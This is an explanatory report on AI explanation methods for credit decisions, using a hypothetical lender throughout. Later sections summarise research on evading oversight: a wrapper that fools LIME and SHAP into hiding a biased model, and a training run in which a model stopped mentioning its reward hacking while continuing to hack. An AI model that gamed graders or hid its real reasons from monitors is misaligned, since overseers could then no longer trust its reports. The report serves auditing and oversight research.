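The loan officer needs no separate explanation, because the formula shows how the score was reached. The legal scholar 安晋城 distinguishes this built-in transparency from transparency added afterwards, and separates models that people can observe, take apart or simulate. The officer can simulate this scorecard by calculating the score by hand. If it had 200 inputs, each weight would still have a meaning, but nobody could hold the whole calculation in mind.

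Reading the formula can help the officer find some of the 30 mistaken refusals. Suppose the file shows that the applicant moved to a new employer last year after 15 years in the same profession. The officer can see that the applicant lost 10 points for short tenure, and may judge that years in the current job are a poor measure of this person's security. Crediting just five years would bring the score to 580. AESIA illustrates the same weakness with a roller coaster, where a child's height directly affects safety and age is only a rough stand-in. An interpretable model can rely on a bad stand-in as easily as any other model, but here the officer can see it.

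This approach mostly burdens the developer, who has to select and prepare the inputs carefully. A simple formula may also miss real patterns. For example, if high debt were a danger sign mainly for people in new jobs, this scorecard could not represent that. Developers can add some flexibility by giving each input a curve instead of a fixed weight, or by using a short decision tree. Publishing the formula would let competitors copy it and applicants game it, but the lender could show it only to the officer and regulators.

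An interpretable model can serve all three audiences. The officer reads the points for one case, an inspector reads the whole formula, and the lender can use the same numbers to identify the main reasons to give in an applicant's letter.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution produces something like the last column of the table for a model that nobody can read directly. It compares the applicant's score with that of a reference case, here the average applicant, and divides the difference among the inputs. The difference is −25, with −10 from tenure and −15 from debt.

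One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software changes the average applicant into the refused one, one input at a time, and records how the score moves. If it changes tenure first, the score falls from 597 to 587, and changing the debt ratio then lowers it to 572. In the reverse order, the score falls to 582 and then to 572. The software averages each input's effect over all possible orders. In this scorecard the order makes no difference, because each input adds or subtracts points independently of the other.

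Now suppose a more complex model takes off six further points when someone has both less than two years in the job and a debt ratio above 50%. The applicant scores 566. Tenure lowers the score by 10 points if the software changes it first and by 16 if it changes it second, so its average share is −13. Debt lowers the score by 15 or 21 points, so its share is −18. The shares add up to the new gap of −31, but an officer who sees only −13 and −18 cannot tell that six of those points come from the combination.

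The choice of reference case also affects the explanation. If the refused applicant is compared under the original scorecard with someone exactly at the cutoff, who has three years in the job and a debt ratio of 52%, tenure and debt each account for −4. Debt was the main reason in the earlier comparison but is only an equal reason here, and both calculations are correct. An officer who does not know the reference case could easily misread the result, so providers should state it in the instructions for use.

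Exact calculation requires much more computation as inputs are added. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of changed and unchanged values. Software therefore usually samples some of them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Another method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. That formula applies only to applicants similar to this one, and it can change depending on which altered versions are generated.

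AESIA mentions a related approach, in which software probes a black-box model and builds a readable substitute from its inputs and outputs. The agency cautions that this does not make the model fully transparent. Developers can test how closely an attribution or a substitute follows the original model, and the results are an important reason for caution.

Attribution is most useful to overseers and developers. The officer can check a single case for a suspicious reason, and an analyst can add up the attributions across the day's 1,000 applications to see which inputs matter most. Attribution helps applicants less, because "−15 for debt" doesn't tell them how much lower their debt would have to be to change the decision.

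### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant is eight points short of the cutoff. Each percentage point in the debt ratio lowers the score by half a point, so a ratio of 44% would have been enough. Each year in the job adds two points, so five years would also have been enough. Applicants can use either answer without knowing the formula.

There are many other answers. Two years in the job and a debt ratio of 48% would also give exactly 580. Software usually looks for the smallest change that leads to approval, which in the earlier notation means finding data *x*′ that minimise the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) while keeping *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*. Someone has to decide how to measure that distance, since there is no natural way to convert years into percentage points.

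A common solution is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If time in the job typically varies by 4 years and the debt ratio by 10 percentage points, four more years in the job is 1 unit of change and a 16-point cut in the debt ratio is 1.6 units. The software recommends the smaller change, which is more time in the job. If the typical variation is 2 years and 20 points, the figures are 2 and 0.8, and it recommends less debt, even though the model is the same. Developers can also rule out changes that a person cannot make, or cannot make soon. The applicant may be able to pay off debt this year but cannot gain four years in the job in that time.

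A counterfactual reveals very little of the model. The complex model with the six-point penalty gives the same two answers, 44% or five years, because either change also removes the penalty, so an applicant would never learn that the penalty exists. In the original scorecard, any debt ratio below 44% would work too, so the applicant can safely aim lower. In a more complex model, aiming lower may not be safe, as the example from Günther and colleagues showed. The answer can also go out of date. If the lender raises the cutoff to 590 while the applicant is paying off debt, reaching 44% will no longer be enough.

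The search takes computing time because the software may have to run the model many times for each person. Detailed answers also reveal where the cutoff lies, which can help people game the system.

Counterfactuals mainly help the people affected by a decision, which is why AESIA recommends them. In one of its examples, a family learns that it would receive the benefit if it added details of a dependent relative missing from the application. The counterfactual reveals a mistake in the data, which the family can fix without changing its circumstances. For the loan officer, a counterfactual is mainly useful for showing that a case was close, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was right.

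### A language model's own account

A lender could instead have a large language model read the application and bank statements, recommend a decision, and then explain it. The model would write a fluent paragraph, perhaps citing the applicant's short time in their job and high debt.

A language model asked to explain its recommendation on an application would generate the explanation as it generates any other text, piece by piece, from the application, the recommendation and the request for reasons. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind the recommendation. It might be accurate, but the officer reviewing the application would have no formula to check it against. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can influence the answer, but it can still leave out something that affected the answer.

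This explanation costs the provider almost nothing, and anyone can read it. It is also risky, because a clear, confident paragraph may persuade an officer more than a table of points would, even when the paragraph is wrong.

Providers often also build on a language model that another company supplies and keeps closed. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of the high-risk system must still show that it complies, but the Act entitles the provider to only high-level information about the underlying model. The EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the fuller technical documentation. The Act expects the companies to arrange access to the missing information through written agreements, which a small provider may find difficult to negotiate with a much larger supplier.

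The provider can still test a closed model from outside. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing particular details from a CV and measuring how the score changes. The lender could delete the line about employment and rerun the application. If the recommendation does not change, an explanation based on short tenure looks doubtful, but the test is not conclusive because another input may have been enough for a refusal. With an open model, developers can also apply attribution methods to its internal workings.

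A language model is much safer when used only to put another method's results into words. The scorecard would supply the score of 572, the main reasons and the 44% alternative, and the language model would write them up as a letter. Ordinary software could then check that every figure in the letter matched the calculation. The letter would suit applicants well, and the officer could still consult the original numbers.

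### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of black boxes with added explanations. Her best-known statement of this view is the 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

She argues, in part, that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it would be an equivalent model and the lender could use it directly. If a simple substitute agrees with the black box on 90% of applications, it misdescribes 100 of the lender's 1,000 daily decisions, and the officer does not know which ones.

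She also disputes the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of well-prepared, meaningful variables. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used. Rudin and her colleagues also built an interpretable credit model for a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and report that it was about as accurate as black-box models on the same data. Her explanation is that many different models often fit a data set almost equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple.

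Rudin proposes barring black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither the AI Act nor the Chinese measures contain such a rule. AESIA's advice to choose the simplest adequate model comes close. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to state which alternatives they rejected and why.

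Even in lending, there is evidence against Rudin's claim about accuracy. In a 2015 benchmark, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classification methods on eight credit-scoring data sets and found that several complex methods predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the industry's usual simple model. This doesn't refute Rudin, because a carefully built interpretable model may do better than plain logistic regression, but lenders should test her claim on their own data. The claim is also weaker for images, speech and free text, where neural networks have a much larger advantage and the raw inputs, such as single pixels, mean little to a person.

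In an article published a few months before Rudin's, the philosopher Alex John London responded to calls for explainable medical AI by arguing that accuracy matters more than explanation, at least in medicine. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials without anyone knowing how they worked. The comparison is reasonable for a diagnostic system that researchers have tested against confirmed diagnoses, but it works less well for credit. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Its evidence of accuracy is therefore weakest for the 300 people it refused, to whom accuracy matters most, and this is a good reason to want a model whose reasoning the officer can inspect.

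Machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, because a large enough one is as hard to follow as a neural network. This is compatible with Rudin's proposal, since she too requires models to be simple enough for their particular users. But it means regulators cannot approve a model merely because it is a decision tree. Researchers have separately tested in experiments whether people make better decisions with simpler models.

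The fairest comparison for the lender would count the people still wrongly refused after the loan officer's review. Suppose the scorecard wrongly refused 30 people a day and a complex model wrongly refused 25. The scorecard would still leave fewer people wrongly refused if it helped the officer catch at least six more of these mistakes a day than the complex model's explanations did.

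## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its scorecard with a neural network and buys software that explains each refusal. The software gives high debt as the main reason for one refusal. The loan officer confirms that the debt figure is correct and lets the refusal stand. If the network in fact relied on the applicant's postcode, the officer has checked the wrong thing and cannot tell from the screen. The officer can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but needs a separate test to find out whether it is faithful to the network.

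The scorecard does not need a test of whether its explanation is true to the model, because its formula is the model. Neither the AI Act nor China's ethics review measures prescribe such a test for post-hoc explanations. The Act does require instructions for use to be correct, and Chinese reviewers consider whether the technical means of explanation are effective. A misleading explanation tool would arguably fail both standards, but providers have to choose their own checks.

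### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels behind an image's classification. They made maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones. They worked layer by layer from the output and made new maps at each stage. They then measured how similar the old and new maps were, for example by comparing how they ranked the pixels.

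Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even after the network had lost everything it had learned. The maps from two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. The failing methods looked convincing because their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may assume the network recognised the bird by its shape.

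The maps from another method, Integrated Gradients, still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This is because the method multiplies its result by the input, which keeps the original picture visible. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, were scrambled almost immediately. Developers therefore need to compare the numbers as well as look at the maps.

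Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The lender could run a similar test by shuffling the records of which past borrowers repaid, retraining the model, and explaining its scores for the same 300 applicants. If debt and tenure still ranked highest in the same order, the explanations would probably reflect little of what the real model had learned.

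A method that produces meaningless numbers can pass these tests, as long as the numbers change with the weights. The tests also require access to the weights or the training data, which a bank that buys its model may not have.

More advanced methods can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for making many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point to similar false findings in AI, where feature attribution and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.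 For the lender, an attribution of −15 for debt would then come with a margin of error and the figure that randomised models typically produce.

### Removing the inputs that supposedly matter

A tester can also change an input listed in the explanation and run the model again. The scorecard gave the refused applicant 572 points, with −15 for debt and −10 for tenure. Replacing the applicant's debt ratio with the average raises the score by 15 points to 587, and replacing the tenure instead raises it by 10 to 582. Both changes match the explanation, so it passes the test. For a complex model, testers repeat this over many cases. If removing the top-ranked inputs changes scores no more than removing random ones, the explanation is not faithful.

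Changing one input can create an applicant who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The model never learned from such people, so its score for them may mean little. A variant called "remove and retrain" avoids this by deleting the inputs from the data and training a new model. But the new model may recover the same information from other inputs, for example by estimating tenure from age, so the result partly describes the data instead of the original model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) also point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who use explanations often cannot access the underlying model.

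### One penalty with several correct explanations

Even without these problems, two sound methods can give different answers. Suppose a model takes 10 points off an applicant's score only when the applicant has both short tenure and high debt. Three calculations explain the loss as follows.

| Calculation | Points due to short tenure | Points due to high debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has neither | 5 | 5 | 10 |
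| Removing one factor at a time | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has short tenure but low debt | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the top row, whichever factor the software adds first has no effect and whichever it adds second removes 10 points, so each factor removes 5 on average. In the middle row, lengthening the tenure restores all 10 points, and so does lowering the debt. The shares therefore add up to twice the actual loss. In the bottom row, the two applicants differ only in their debt, so debt accounts for the entire loss.

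All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The top row divides the penalty fairly between the factors, the middle row shows what would happen if one factor changed, and the bottom row shows why this applicant did worse than one other specific person. An officer who reads "5 and 5" could easily conclude that a longer tenure would restore only 5 points.

The clearest explanation is the rule itself, which assigns 10 points to the combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attribution to groups can succeed. The lender's software could likewise list "short tenure with high debt" as one item.

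Removing one factor at a time can also hide a factor's effect. Suppose the model deducts 10 points if at least one of two factors is present. For an applicant with both, removing just one would not change the score, so the test would give zero for each factor even though together they lower the score by 10 points. Testers should therefore remove factors in groups as well as individually.

### Comparing methods

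Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision and look for agreement. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always did this. Twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Most interviewees compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, rather than the raw numbers, because different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, while *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position. If one method lists debt, tenure and missed payments as the lender's top three reasons, and another lists debt,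 income and tenure, feature agreement is two thirds. Rank agreement is one third, because only debt has the same place in both lists.

The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several kinds of model. They also showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a bank cannot assume its experts will know how to settle a disagreement.

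Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove faithfulness either. Two methods may share a weakness, and developers can produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This may help people who use the explanations, but an auditor could no longer treat agreement as independent confirmation. Comparing methods is more useful for finding cases that need a closer look.

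### What attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives shares that add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. A linear method, when applied to a model that simply adds up separate effects, bases each input's share only on that input's own effect. SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients. When people use such attributions to predict how a moderately flexible model would respond to a changed input, they are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing unless they can make strong further assumptions about the model or data.

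For example, suppose a debt ratio of 60%, compared with an average of 30%, has an attribution of −15 points in two models. In the first, the score rises steadily as the ratio falls, while in the second it drops as the ratio falls from 60% to 50%, then rises. An applicant who cut their ratio from 60% to 55% would gain points under the first model and lose points under the second, but the attribution is the same because it compares only the scores at 60% and 30%.

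The theorem is mainly a reason not to use attributions as advice or as proof that a model ignores some input. It does not show that attributions are usually wrong. Many lenders require that more debt can never raise a score, which would rule out the second model. The lender can also answer the applicant's question directly by running the model with a debt ratio of 55%.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that every input is put in order. Suppose income and account balance rise and fall together. A lender's model trained in March may rely more on income, and an equally accurate one trained in April more on balance. A faithful ranking would change between the two models, and a stable one would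 misdescribe at least one of them. The lender could avoid both problems by reporting a tie, but the ranking would then be incomplete. For an applicant, a tie is probably better than a "main reason" that depends on when the model was retrained.

### Explanations that hide bias

So far, the provider has been trying to get the explanation right. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied a provider that wants to deceive. Many of the altered applications that LIME and SHAP feed to a model look unlike any real one, so a provider can train a second program to recognise them. The provider then wraps the biased model *f* in a larger system *e* that also contains a harmless model *ψ*:

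*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real applicant, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

Real applicants get the biased decision, while the explanation software mostly sees the harmless model.

One of the experiments used German data on 1,000 loan applicants, with a tenth held back for testing. The biased model decided only by gender, and the harmless one used the loan payment as a share of income. Under attack, LIME ranked the harmless input as the most important for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. On US data about the risk of reoffending, where the biased model used only race, the figures were 100% for LIME and 84% for SHAP.

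The attack on SHAP was less complete. The system designed to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased model every time, but the one designed to fool SHAP did so for only 80% of the German test applicants, so hiding the bias meant changing some decisions. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on reoffending and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were much better at detecting the hidden bias. A provider that knew which combination auditors were using might still adapt its wrapper to fool it.

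In this case, an auditor would have found the discrimination with a much simpler check, comparing approval rates for men and women among real applicants. The model approved one group and refused the other. Subtler discrimination takes more careful statistics to detect, but regulators looking for bias should still examine real decisions, and the code if they can get it, before they rely on an explanation.

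### Choosing a convenient explanation

A provider can also mislead people without a hidden wrapper. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that complex models have no uniquely correct post-hoc explanation. A provider with an interest in the outcome can therefore choose a defensible explanation that the affected person or an examiner cannot contest.

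The 10-point penalty shows how this could happen. Suppose a refused applicant complains that the lender penalises people who recently returned to work after raising children. The lender could compare the applicant with someone who also has short tenure, as in the bottom row of the table, and report that tenure contributed nothing and debt contributed 10 points. An expert who repeated the calculation would get the same numbers. Only someone who asked about the reference case, or tried a longer tenure and saw the applicant regain the 10 points, would discover that tenure mattered.

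The problem is much smaller when developers use explanations to find faults in their own models, because they have little reason to fool themselves. In a dispute, the lender should not choose the explanation method after seeing the complaint. It could fix the method, settings and reference case in advance and disclose them with the result. Letting an inspector run other comparisons would be a further check. Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require any of these measures.

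### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause

If the lender uses a large language model, it may want to treat the model's written reasoning as the explanation. It can test this reasoning by adding a cue to the input and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed the answer, they checked whether the model's text described the cue's influence. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Even at 59%, many influences would be missing from the lender's file. The lender could run a similar test by adding a note that a branch manager dislikes an application.

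Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. The cheating was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. According to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

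In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not involve a production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems. But the lender could cause the same problem by penalising a model for writing about an applicant's nationality. The model might stop mentioning nationality in its reasoning while nationality continued to affect its decisions. It would be safer to test the decisions directly by changing the nationality and rerunning the application.

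More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can still give an officer useful leads, but if it doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor played no part.

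### Reading the model's internals

Researchers could examine the model's internal calculations instead of relying on its own account. A neural network consists largely of *neurons*, small units that each compute a number from the outputs of earlier units. Many researchers have thought that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly because a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. They therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts, which meant that they were studying an approximation of the network.

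In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

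In a follow-up by Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons were accurate enough to make predictions. They gave the descriptions to a second model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong outputs with outputs simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. These tests of faithfulness are demanding because a vague or merely plausible description would probably fail them.

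Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Explaining one refusal could therefore involve a very large number of neurons, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

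Larger models seem to need more neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this number in 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text as the smallest. Other researchers doubt that much has changed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

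Evidence from inside the model can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses strong connections between parts of a network that never work together in practice. Someone reading the weights could mistake such a connection for part of the model's reasoning, so researchers still have to switch a part off and check whether the output changes.

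For now, examining a model's internals seems more useful for investigating a particular suspicion than for explaining each refusal. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviour in models given additional training. An auditor of the lender's language model could look for neurons that respond to nationality, switch them off and rerun the 300 refusals. If many decisions changed, nationality would be a likely cause, although the auditor would have to check that switching off other neurons did not have the same effect. If nothing changed, the model might still be using nationality through neurons the auditor had missed. The auditor would also need access to the model's weights, which a lender that rents a closed model cannot provide.

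## Testing whether explanations give people real understanding

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person reading it. Suppose the hypothetical lender's software correctly reports that high debt took 15 points off an applicant's score. The loan officer may feel better informed without finding any more of the 30 mistaken refusals among the day's 300. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps, and few researchers run them, as Ashley Suh and colleagues reported in a 2025 conference paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

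These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Felt understanding* is how well people think they understand the model. *Prediction* is how well they can say what the model will do with a new application. *Error detection* is how well they can tell when the model is wrong, so that the officer overturns only mistaken refusals. An officer with the lender's scorecard could predict every score and still not notice that time in the current job is a poor measure for someone who has just changed employers.

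Error detection matters most for oversight because the AI Act expects overseers to decide when to disregard or override an output. It is also harder to measure, since researchers need to know the right answers, and many studies measure one of the other outcomes instead. Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2020 that these substitutes can mislead, because neither people's ratings of explanations nor their success at predicting an AI's output reliably indicated how well they made decisions with its help.

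### Explanations with nothing in them

In a psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone go ahead of them. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother, who dislikes salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, for instance that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Real and empty explanations produced similar trust ratings, mostly higher than in the group without any. When the app recommended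 salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, compared with nobody in the group without them. The groups were tiny and the decision was trivial, so this result is only suggestive.

A larger experiment separates satisfaction from learning. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, a third received useful explanations, a third empty ones and a third none.

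The useful and empty explanations satisfied people equally, but only the useful ones improved test results. People who received them made smaller errors than the group with empty explanations, and earned higher bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. The empty explanations did no better than none. This is good evidence that explanations can teach people something and that satisfaction surveys cannot be used to identify the ones that do. However, the task was easier than the loan officer's in one respect, because the researchers wrote the useful explanations to match a calculator they treated as correct, while the officer has to learn when a model is wrong.

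Trust scores are a similarly weak guide. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that every format tested raised trust. But stated trust may be a poor predictor of behaviour. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), an experiment on AI fact-checking of health claims, stated trust was only weakly related to how far people changed their opinions.

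Poor explanations can reduce people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Those who received plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A faithful explanation could therefore make an officer distrust an accurate model if the model's real reasons look strange.

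### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in a setting close to the lender's. Participants played private lenders on a loan platform where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The platform explained the predictions with Shapley values, shown as coloured cells in a table of 16 loan requests.

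In an online study, 107 people first saw the predictions alone and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. After they saw the explanations, this rose to 4.75. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and averaged 2.66 correct answers, while guessing would have given 1.86. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanation. In a supervised study, 40 people spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations but averaged only 2.85 correct answers.

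The participants did better than guessing, so they learned something. But nobody took the test without explanations, so some of that knowledge may have come from the predictions alone. On average, they had no more than about ten minutes with the explanations. A loan officer who used such a table for months might learn more, but might also never take a test that revealed the gaps in their understanding.

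### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants saw either the model's formula or only its predictions, and the model appeared to use either two inputs or eight. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

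People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped them. The researchers also included apartments that the model badly misjudged. One of these, described in the 2021 version of the paper, had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In two of the first three experiments, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting such mistakes than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra detail kept participants from noticing how odd the apartment was.

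This casts doubt on the idea that interpretable models are enough to make oversight work. An officer busy following the scorecard's arithmetic may pay less attention to the applicant. Rudin's case for such models still partly holds, because developers and inspectors can examine the formula. The participants here were also laypeople, and an experienced professional might be quicker to notice an unusual case.

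In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

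This effect can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Suppose the loan officer cannot tell good refusals from bad ones and accepts 80% of each, and explanations then raise this to 90%.

| | Officer accepts 80% | Officer accepts 90% | Officer accepts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals upheld, of 270 | 216 | 243 | 270 |
| Mistaken refusals overturned, of 30 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Right decisions, of 300 | 222 (74%) | 246 (82%) | 270 (90%) |

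The explanations seem to have made the officer more accurate, but the officer now catches half as many of the system's mistakes. If accuracy were the only measure, the best officer would be one who never overturned the system's decisions. Experiments on oversight therefore need to measure how many mistakes people catch separately from their overall accuracy.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, two of them on credit and one on real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score and, in most cases, a bar chart of Shapley values with written reasons. The experiment compared eight ways of calculating these values with a control condition with no explanation, and each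 participant worked under several conditions in random order.

None of the eight versions improved the accuracy of decisions, but explanations consistently made reviewers more confident. Common technical measures, including one for faithfulness, also poorly predicted how clear reviewers found an explanation or how confident they felt. So even if the lender picked the most faithful explanation tool on the market, its officers might not make better decisions. With 37 participants, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy. Still, most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and probably would not have wanted this result.

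*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on people working with an AI agent. Participants without explanations scored 125 on average, and those with explanations scored 114. The comparison included only 38 results, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Results across many experiments

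Combining experiments gives a more favourable but less certain picture. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, which makes results from different tasks comparable. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

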